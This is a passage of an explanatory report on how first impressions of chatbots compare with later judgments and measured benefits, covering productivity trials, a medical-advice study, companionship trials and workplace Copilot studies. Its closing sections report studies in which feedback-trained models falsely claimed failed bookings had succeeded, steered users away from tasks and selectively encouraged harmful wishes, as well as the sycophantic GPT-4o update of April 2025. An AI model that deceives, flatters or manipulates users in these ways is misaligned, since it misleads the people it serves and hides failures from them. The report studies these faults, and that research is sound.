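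Those agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after the maintainers commented. The rejection rate therefore does not fairly measure what current agents can achieve with feedback. But UserSWE also relies mainly on tests, so some of the fixes it counts as successful would probably need more work before a maintainer accepted them.

### Finished freelance jobs

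The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to measuring whether a client would accept the work. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that someone had paid a professional to do, and the score is the share of projects on which reviewers judge the agent's result to be at least as good as the professional's. At the index's launch, the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

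The reviewers judge the work when it is delivered, so they can miss a fault that would appear only after months of use. But they see a finished product beside a professional's version, which gives them much more to judge than a voter has after one reply.

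## Can people tell whether a chatbot has helped them?

Someone who has finished a job with a chatbot knows more about it than a voter who has read one reply, because they have seen which corrections the work needed and roughly how long everything took. Asking for a verdict at that point is still not a simple cure for hasty votes. Unlike the reviewers on the Remote Labor Index, most users have no second version of the job to compare with their own, and they can be wrong even about whether the chatbot saved them time.

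### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

The best-known example is a trial that METR ran with the AI tools of February to June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each job. They completed 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without.

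Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. The jobs actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. On a job that would take an hour without AI, they expected to take 46 minutes with it, later believed they had taken 48, and actually took 71. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

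The measured times came from the programmers themselves, who recorded how long each job took. Taken together, these records contradicted the overall impression that the same people gave at the end. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell a long job from a short one, but they misjudged the difference that AI made.

No programmer did the same job twice, so none of them saw how long an AI-assisted job would have taken without AI. Each did about 15 jobs, which ranged from minutes to hours. Suppose a programmer's jobs average two hours, with a standard deviation of one hour, and the programmer does eight with AI and seven without. Even if AI had no effect, the two averages would typically differ by about half an hour by chance. A 19% slowdown adds 23 minutes to a two-hour job, so one person could easily miss it.

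Random errors would have pushed some of the programmers' estimates up and others down, so chance doesn't explain why they believed AI had sped them up. Their average estimate was close to their forecast, so many of them may have kept believing what they had expected. The work may also have felt easier. Some programmers said that using AI took less effort, and screen recordings showed them spending a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the AI's output. If AI makes work less tiring, that is a benefit even when it doesn't save time.

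The trial's main limitation is that it studied only 16 experts, all working on very large projects with strict standards. They had far more background on the code than the AI had, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned that results could differ with newer models or less familiar code. Even for this group, the confidence interval ran from a 2% to a 39% slowdown.

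### When using AI makes the judgment worse

People make a similar mistake about much smaller tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 600 people to predict how long tasks such as finding a spelling error or writing a thank-you note would take. They randomly assigned 1,001 people, 307 of whom had also made predictions, to do the tasks either alone or with GPT-4o.

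People expected AI to save them an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, which could have been due to chance. On the easier tasks, people took 10 seconds longer with AI because they had to write a prompt and read the reply. They predicted their times without AI about correctly, so their mistake was in predicting how long the tasks would take with it. People did find the tasks easier with AI, rating their effort at 1.74 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 without it.

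A third experiment, with 592 people, tested whether experience corrects the mistake. Some participants had to do two tasks with AI, and others had to do them alone. Everyone then chose whether to use AI for each of two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster.

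Yu and colleagues found that people can use a tool and come away with a less accurate idea of how much time it saves. They studied only tasks of less than five minutes, within a single session, so their result doesn't show what happens after months of use.

### Newer tools and missing tasks

METR's 2025 finding of a slowdown is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial.

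| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR (2026) considers the new estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

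Holding tasks back from a trial can hide the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 4 hours out of 20, or 20%. If the developer keeps those four jobs out of the trial, the researchers will measure no saving. The first trial may have had some of this problem too. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had not submitted tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

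METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, estimates that developers there did about 1.5 times as much work with AI. The company was unusually keen on AI, and the study counted only one kind of output and none of the later drawbacks.

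Developers' own estimates are higher still. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median estimates of how much more *valuable* it made their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Both answers could be right, because a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time even if it adds little to the project.

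METR doubts that the gains are as large as people reported. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. But these were the most extreme answers in a survey that few invitees completed, so they are weak evidence about the typical respondent.

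In METR's 2025 trial, 16 developers overestimated AI's help by an average of 39 percentage points, but the size of the gap with current tools is unknown. METR knew of no other study that had collected opinions and experimental results from the same people on the same measure. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, finds about 70 points between the highest self-reported gains and the lowest independent measurements, but those figures come from different people doing different work.

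When people refuse to work without AI, a study can give everyone a model and vary which one they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training script run faster. A random draw gave each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Like a leaderboard, the pilot tried to show which of two models is better, but it did so by comparing what people achieved with them. It used only one task, so the speed-up may not apply to other work.

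### Preferences among coding assistants

An older experiment, *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), compared several models in a similar way and also recorded what programmers thought of them. Some models suggested the next few lines as the programmer typed, as many coding assistants did in 2023 and 2024, and others answered questions in a chat window. The 243 programmers, most of them students, had 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Each had one model or none.

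Programmers without AI averaged 400 seconds per task. The times and ratings below combine both forms of help, but the acceptance rates cover only suggestions made during typing.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 64 seconds less | 5% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 10 seconds more | 9% | 4.2 |

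Programmers worked faster with the larger CodeLlama than with the smaller one but liked it less. They complained that its suggestions ignored the rest of their code. Its chat version took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. Mozannar and colleagues concluded that preferences did not track productivity.

The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. The difference between accepting 5% and 9% of suggestions could be due to chance. GPT-3.5, the favourite of these three, also saved the most time. Each model had only about 25 to 35 users per form of help, and no model clearly increased the number of tasks people completed. GPT-4o, which the researchers added later, got the highest rating of any chat model, but its users were not clearly faster than those who chatted with GPT-3.5. The safest reading is that programmers' ratings only weakly indicated how much time a model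 saved.

Whether the programmers kept the code they had accepted was more informative. Code from the larger CodeLlama was more likely to stay unchanged for the next minute than code from the smaller one, which fits the difference in speed. People sometimes accept a suggestion just to see it laid out, then delete it. Counting what they keep allows for this, although a minute is too short to reveal most bugs.

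### Medical advice that users did not take in

The programmers could at least test their code, but a person who asks a chatbot about a headache has no such check and may misjudge both the advice and their own use of it.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read about a fictional patient, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, then named the medical conditions that might be relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a health website. They collected 600 answers from each group.

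When the models answered alone from the full text of each case, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. When people used the same models, fewer than 34.5% of answers in every chatbot group named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right action.

The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users did, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of the chatbot users' answers named one, about 47% of the control group's would.

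Part of the loss happened on the way to the chatbot and part on the way back:

| Model | Relevant condition named by the model alone | Mentioned in conversation with a user | Named in the user's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

Users often left out necessary facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user began with only part of the information needed, and in seven of those the user added more symptoms later. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the chatbot's advice. Two users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which were signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told the user who also mentioned that the headache came on suddenly to seek emergency care, and told the other to lie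 down in a dark room.

In at least 31% of conversations with each model, a relevant condition came up but the user left it out of their final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 39% were relevant, so users did little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

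In a survey after the task, GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had been worse at naming relevant conditions and no better at choosing what to do. Users of the other two models were about as willing as the control group. The GPT-4o users' recommendations would have been misleading as evidence of better decisions. People can recommend chatbots without claiming that one helped them on this occasion, and some may have valued GPT-4o's clear explanations.

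Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and current models may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants also weren't ill, so they had less reason to read carefully than a frightened patient would. Still, an accuracy score for a model working alone can't replace a test with people. Simulated users couldn't replace people in this study either. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but it did well on different cases than people did.

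### The missing comparison

An Arena voter sees two replies but not what happens when someone acts on them. The developers in METR's trials saw how each job turned out, but never saw the same job done both with and without AI. The participants in the medical study had no second conversation to compare with their own, and no patient who got better or worse.

Waiting before asking for a verdict supplies at most the outcome, and often not all of it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) argues that some of the time AI seems to save has only moved, for example from the person who writes a report to whoever finds the mistake in it. In its basic model, a worker checks the AI's output for errors, and κ is the average number of minutes needed to find an error that is there. If the AI makes m times as many errors as the worker thinks, the worker checks too little and loses

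κ(m − 1 − ln m)

minutes overall. Suppose κ is 10 and the AI makes three times as many errors as the worker believes. The worker saves 10 × ln 3, or about 11, minutes of checking, but the extra errors that slip through cost 20 minutes later, for a net loss of 9. The worker notices the 11 minutes straight away. If a colleague spends the other 20, the worker may never hear about them and will quite sincerely report that the AI saved time.

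A later verdict is more useful if people have since been given the information they lacked at first, such as the result of an independent check or a record of similar jobs done without AI. The developers in METR's first trial had recorded times that contradicted their own judgment, but only a comparison across all 246 jobs showed this. Asking them again a month later, without that comparison, would have given them no new reason to change their minds.

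## How do judgments change over weeks and months of use?

People may change their minds about a chatbot after a month, even without a comparison to correct their first impression. The excitement of a new tool fades, and users learn what it does well and how to ask for it. Some come to rely on it, while others stop using it. Researchers track these changes with longitudinal studies, which measure the same people repeatedly over days, weeks or months.

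Studies over weeks or months can measure whether people still use a chatbot, whether they still rate it highly, or whether they are better off, and the results can differ. A shopkeeper who has a chatbot draft the weekly orders might keep it only because it holds all the supplier details, or might enjoy using it even though it saves no time, and neither would be evidence of sustained usefulness.

### Second thoughts about a reply

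The most direct approach is to show people a reply they have already rated and ask them to rate it again. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) did this and found that changes in ratings were concentrated in particular conversations and on particular questions. Ratings of trust in the reply shifted most clearly overall.

In interviews, second thoughts about a rating came from new evidence or a chance reminder, not simply from the passing of time. Some participants said they had changed a rating after running the chatbot's code or trying out an idea. Others reconsidered only when a colleague's message or something they were reading happened to remind them of the earlier advice. Checking with another model, a website or a person sometimes confirmed the first rating, sometimes undermined it, and sometimes left the participant unsure.

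The wording of the question can also affect people's judgments. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of people who ask chatbots subjective questions about their own lives, compared models' original replies with replies from retrained versions. People preferred the originals when asked for their immediate preference. When asked to consider their own self-discovery, they chose the retrained versions more often, though not clearly more than half the time. Some of the difference between immediate and considered preferences may therefore appear without any time passing.

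### Does the appeal wear off?

*Not Just Novelty* (Long, Gero and Chilton, 2024) is an early study of whether people tire of AI tools. In 2023, it recruited 13 computer science researchers to use a writing tool that ran on GPT-4, and one dropped out after the first day. Over three weeks, the other 12 each wrote ten opening tweets to interest the public in a technical topic. The tool took them through seven steps, from finding an everyday example to polishing the final text, and they could edit its instructions to the model at each step.

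On average, participants said they fully understood the tool after 4.3 sessions, or about an hour and a half of use. Their average rating of its usefulness rose from 5.47 out of 7 before that point to 6.32 after it. Ratings of the seven steps barely changed, but the rating for editing the instructions rose from 5.07 to 5.87. Long and colleagues concluded that the benefit came mainly from learning to adapt the tool.

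The rise is probably real but may be smaller than it looks. One participant, whose theoretical topics did not suit the tool, never got used to it. The researchers counted all ten of that person's sessions as "before", so the two averages don't cover quite the same people. The participants also judged their own tweets. They received up to $150 for finishing, so the study can't show whether they would have kept using the tool unpaid.

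The tool also offered a complete tweet at the first step, and participants could accept it and stop there. They did so in only 13 of 120 sessions, and often turned it down because it was wrong or badly constructed. A vote on that first draft would have missed most of what these users came to value.

### Liking and wanting

People notice friendliness immediately, so it is a good test of whether first impressions last. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 2,028 adults in the UK. Every weekday, participants talked for five to ten minutes with a version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024.

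The researchers had found a pattern in the model's internal activity that makes it seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, expressing emotions or claiming to have had experiences. They added or subtracted this pattern, called a steering vector, to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to extremely warm. They randomly assigned each participant to one version.

Psychologists distinguish *liking* something from *wanting* it, because people sometimes keep seeking things they enjoy less and less, as some gamblers do. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after every conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. They measured wanting by asking once a week how sad participants felt that the week's conversations were over, a feeling the researchers call separation distress.

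The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Average lead of the warm versions | What happened to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 points | Shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 points (no clear difference) | No clear change |
| User feels understood | 10.3 points | Shrank |
| Separation distress | 6.0 points | Grew |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.8 points | Measured at the end |

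Between the first session and the twentieth, engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm chatbots and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. The warm versions were still ahead after a month, so someone relying on first impressions would have correctly picked them as more engaging but overestimated their lead nearly threefold. If both trends continued at the same rate, which nobody has tested, the lead would disappear after about 12 more sessions.

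The warm and cold versions scored about the same on helpfulness at the start and throughout the month, so a first-day question about helpfulness would not have misled anyone. This suggests that the choice of question matters as well as its timing.

Wanting, by contrast, increased. Separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, so some of it may have been a reaction to knowing that access would soon end. At the end, 44% of participants chose to stay on without extra pay to say goodbye to the chatbot. The odds of doing so were twice as high as in a separate group who had talked with it only once, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups.

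Kirk and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each person's ratings over time, for liking and for wanting, and sorted people by whether each line went up or down:

| | Wanting rises | Wanting falls |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rises | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking falls | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers treat the 23% who liked the chatbot less but wanted it more over time as showing signs of dependency. That label is rather strong, since a very slight trend counts the same as a steep one. The pattern was also common among people with cold chatbots. The researchers estimated that one additional person would show it for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. This is a difference of about 4 percentage points, which implies rates of roughly 25% and 21%. For warm chatbots combined with emotional conversations, compared with cold ones combined with politics, the figure was one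 in 11, or about 9 points.

A warm chatbot improved participants' mood slightly after each conversation, but less so as the weeks went by. After a month, it had made no measurable difference to their emotional health, loneliness or social connections. The study compared kinds of chatbot, so it doesn't show whether having any chatbot at all helped.

The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to discuss their own lives and the other half to debate UK policy. Compared with the policy group, those who talked about their lives found the chatbot more engaging in the first session, but they rated it 4.3 points less helpful over the whole month and finished with very slightly worse emotional health.

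### Time spent with a chatbot

In another four-week trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI looked at how much people used a chatbot. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), they asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

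People who talked for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so this doesn't show that talking longer caused the harm. Someone having a bad month may both talk more and feel lonelier.

Comparing the expressive voice with text shows why time spent is hard to interpret. People used the expressive voice, the most-used version, for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. The heaviest users in the trial were the most dependent, but among people who talked for equally long, those with the expressive voice were less dependent than those with text. This comparison doesn't fully test the voice's effect, because holding time constant leaves out any harm the voice did by keeping people talking.

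Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly on average during the trial. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The two trials' findings on personal conversations seem to conflict. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people assigned personal topics were slightly less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed their lives relied on it more than those who discussed policy. The difference may come from the comparison groups, since people who chose their own topics could also talk about their lives, or from the different questions the trials used to measure dependence.

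A month of use can also change what people want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) used the same three kinds of conversation with ChatGPT and asked people whether they would turn to AI, a person, or both in various situations. Its full title adds that AI support "shifts preferences even when it is not" chosen. A later judgment may therefore differ from a first impression because people have learned how well the chatbot suits them, or because using it has changed their preferences.

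Such effects are easy to overstate. *LLMs as Oracles* followed people for three weeks as they used a flattering, a balanced or a challenging chatbot. It found no significant difference between the groups in how their use of the chatbot for personal questions changed over time. People with the flattering chatbot did turn to it increasingly often for such questions, while the increase with the balanced one was too small to rule out chance, but without a significant difference between the groups, this doesn't show that flattery caused the increase.

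### The people who leave

Kirk and colleagues retained 91% of the participants who started, and people dropped out at similar rates whichever version they used. Most products lose far more of their users, and those who leave are rarely a random sample.

Suppose 100 people try a chatbot, and 60 rate it 8 out of 10 while 40 rate it 3. The average is 6. If half of the dissatisfied users leave within a month and everyone else keeps the same opinion, the average among the remaining 80 is 6.75. The chatbot appears to have improved with use, although nobody has changed their mind. Careful researchers therefore keep surveying people who have stopped using the chatbot, or at least compare the early ratings of those who left with those of the people who stayed.

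Who drops out may reveal differences between chatbots that ratings miss. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) tested three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot, each with a different level of empathy, over six weeks. Participants rated the versions almost the same. But of the 18 people who dropped out, 9 had their last conversation with the version without empathy, 6 with the standard version and 3 with the empathetic one. The researchers suggest that people may benefit from empathy without noticing it. That is plausible, but with only 18 dropouts the pattern could easily be chance.

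Behavior after a study ends is a more natural test of whether people want to continue. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent 21 days either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. In a later survey of 65 people from each group, 14 said they had kept using the chatbot after the last day and 6 said they still were, compared with 40 and 26 for the word games. This result is a reason not to assume that people act on stated intentions to seek AI companionship, which Kirk and colleagues measured, though the two studies used different chatbots.

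People may also use one chatbot more without preferring it. *Collective Voice* (2025) gave people recovering from eating disorders two chatbots for ten days. Use clearly declined for 6 of 26 participants with one chatbot and for 12 with the other. But how many turns people took with each chatbot was not clearly linked to which one they said they preferred. In interviews, many said they had not meant to choose one over the other. People who vote must pick one, even when they would happily keep both for different purposes.

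### AI assistants at work

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is the largest randomised study of whether staff keep using AI assistants. It followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half got six months of access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft.

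In the first weeks, 55% of the workers with Copilot used it at least once a week, compared with about 37% in the last two months. More than 90% tried it at some point, but only 1.6% used it every week.

Despite the decline, Copilot reduced the time workers spent on email. Before the study, they averaged 11.7 hours a week on it. Those who got Copilot spent 1.3 hours less than the comparison group, a saving that appeared in the first month and persisted. They replied to about as many conversations as before. Perhaps many of those who stopped using Copilot had tried it out of curiosity and had little to lose by giving it up.

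The average of 1.3 hours includes people who hardly used Copilot. To estimate the saving for regular users, who used it in at least half the weeks, Dillon and colleagues in effect calculated

saving for regular users = average saving for everyone offered Copilot / extra share who became regular users.

Their estimate of 3.6 hours implies that the offer turned about 36% of workers into regular users, since 1.3 / 0.36 ≈ 3.6. The calculation assumes that only regular users saved time. If occasional users also saved some, regular users saved less than 3.6 hours each.

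More use didn't always mean a bigger change. Workers used Copilot most in meetings, for example to produce summaries, but spent as long in meetings as before. The summaries may still have been useful, because people could listen without taking notes. The study recorded how long people spent in each program but not the quality of their work, so it doesn't measure productivity. Regular users gained almost four hours a week of uninterrupted time, which would be valuable if they used it well.

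Use also depended heavily on the employer. On average, workers opened Copilot in 6% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and in 75% at the firm with the highest. A worker's firm predicted their Copilot use better than their earlier use of email, meetings and documents did. Since everyone had the same product, usage figures partly measure things like training and management, so they would be a poor way to compare two assistants used at different companies.

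In Australia, the Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) asked staff what they expected before they started. The trial lasted 14 weeks in 2024 and involved 218 people. The Australian Treasury compared the share of their work that participants thought Copilot could support with the share they later said it had supported:

| Share of workload | Expected before the trial | Reported afterwards |
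|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 6% of staff | 59% of staff |
| 25–50% | 75% | 38% |
| 50–75% | 15% | 2% |
| 75–100% | 4% | 1% |

Most participants used Copilot at most two or three times a week, and some stopped using it because it disappointed them. According to the evaluation, the reasons were unrealistic expectations, too little time to learn the tool, and the product itself, which performed worse than AI tools staff had used elsewhere, partly because of the department's security restrictions.

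Copilot could be worth buying even if employees used it little. The Australian Treasury calculated that a mid-level employee would cover the cost of a licence by moving about 13 minutes a week from routine work to more valuable work. Someone who used it once a week to summarise a long meeting might manage that. The evaluation did not measure whether employees did this, and users often misjudge how much time AI saves them.

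Other government trials from 2024 found more enthusiasm than use. In an Australian government-wide trial, 86% of participants wanted to keep Copilot but only one in three used it daily, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*. Their employer paid for it, so they had no financial reason to give it up. At the UK's Department for Business and Trade, 72% of users were satisfied or very satisfied, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*. About 70% of the licences had gone to volunteers, who were probably keener than average. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reported that the department's evaluation found small time savings on most tasks but no evidence that these had improved productivity.

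All these assistants are now out of date, and people may well use current ones more. But the mismatch between enthusiasm, use and benefit does not depend on any particular model, so an employer who measures only one of these three today could make the same mistake.

### Which models people keep using

Usage records cover far more people than any trial. *State of AI* (2026) examined OpenRouter, a service through which developers use models from many companies. It grouped users by the month they first used a model and counted how many came back in later months. Most groups shrank quickly, but a few early ones stayed. The study attributes this to users finding the first model that solved their problem, building their systems around it, and then finding it hard to switch.

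A user who stays for that reason may be getting good value or may be putting up with an inferior model to avoid rebuilding everything. Retention also depends on who the users are. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) followed new users of models for twelve weeks, with data up to April 2026, and found that experienced users stayed longer than others at every point. A model that attracts experienced users could therefore keep more of its users than an equally good rival.

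Early habits also predict who keeps using a chatbot. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) used chat logs to measure how much users varied their requests at first, using the average distance between the wording of their sessions. A 0.1 increase in that distance was associated with 50% to 80% more days of use. The study attributes the additional use to exploring, but people with many uses for a chatbot would both vary their requests and have more reason to come back.

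None of these studies measured how its users would vote in a battle, and no published study appears to link people's arena votes to what later happened to the same people. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, proposes that future work compare changes in Chatbot Arena ratings with the satisfaction of the same user population over time, and follow users for six to twelve months to separate real satisfaction from the effect of unhappy users leaving.

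The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to comparing first-impression votes with later judgments, because the same people rated a chatbot in their first session and again after a month. But each person used only one version, so nobody chose between a warm chatbot and a cold one on the first day and then kept using the one they chose.

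## What happens when models are trained on first impressions?

Kirk and colleagues made some versions of their chatbot warmer on purpose. A developer can do much the same by accident when training a model on replies that people like when they first read them. The model then gives more replies of that kind to everyone, including people who would have chosen differently.

### From a click to a habit

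Preference training usually starts with people's judgments, such as votes between two replies or thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The developer trains a reward model to predict these judgments. The language model then writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores each one, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually combine several scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like a reply among the factors the company considers, and explains that their relative weights shape the finished model.

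A leaderboard gives each model a single score, while a reward model scores individual replies, including ones no person has seen. The reward model commonly uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, with the scores of two replies in place of the strengths of two models.

Suppose a user asks whether a plan to open a café makes sense. Some of the model's replies begin by calling the plan brilliant, and others by pointing out that the rent is too high. If people choose the flattering reply in 60% of otherwise equal pairs, its score will be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

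A common form of preference training rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behavior. If the training works perfectly,

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(Δr/λ),

where Δr is the difference in score and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the model flattered 10% of these users before training and λ is 0.2, it will flatter 46% of them afterwards. If λ is 0.1, it will flatter 87%. A mild preference among the people who gave the ratings can therefore decide what nearly everyone gets.

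The café's success or failure has no effect on this result. Even if the flattered users sign a lease and lose their savings a year later, the model still flatters 87% of the people who ask. If the same people had instead judged the replies after that year, and 60% had chosen the warning about the rent, training would have cut flattery from 10% to about 0.2%.

Many traits that win first-impression votes, such as clear explanations and answers to the question the user asked, also help the user later. Training on these votes reinforces those traits too. It does harm when a trait appeals to users at first but causes them more trouble later, because the reward reflects only the initial appeal.

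To show that training on user ratings caused a fault, researchers need to compare the trained model with the same model before that training, or with a copy trained without the ratings. High ratings for a faulty model are not enough, because the fault may have come from something else and the ratings just did not reflect it.

### An early experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with models that are now old. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

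In one task, a user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot admitted it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Lang and colleagues analyze a very similar case, in which an agent hides its error messages.

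Another task imitated therapy. Some simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging a harmful wish, such as taking drugs, while others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details about their character. It encouraged their harmful wishes and behaved properly with almost everyone else. Its average rating would rise, and most people who tried it would see nothing wrong.

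Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. When 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests of toxicity and *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. After Williams and colleagues removed from the training data any conversations that another model judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped making false claims about its success but learned to steer users away from booking. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the training data.

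The feedback clearly caused these faults, because the original model showed almost none of them in most of the tasks. But the researchers had designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior, so the experiment shows what training can do if some users reward it, not how many real users would. The study by Wen and colleagues used real judges, but a flaw in its training set-up makes its results hard to apply to ordinary preference training.

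### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case with real users began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including more recent data and new ways of using feedback and ChatGPT's memory of its users. It also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the clicks had probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

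A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 points below a frank one on the main signal and 0.4 points above it on the click signal. If clicks count half as much as the main signal, the flattering reply scores 0.1 points lower overall. If the two count equally, it scores 0.1 points higher, and training starts to favour flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the new version on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also tried the version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. In such trials, the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between replies shown side by side, and how much people use the chatbot. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time.

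Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the numbers were favourable. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and has since described that decision as "the wrong call".

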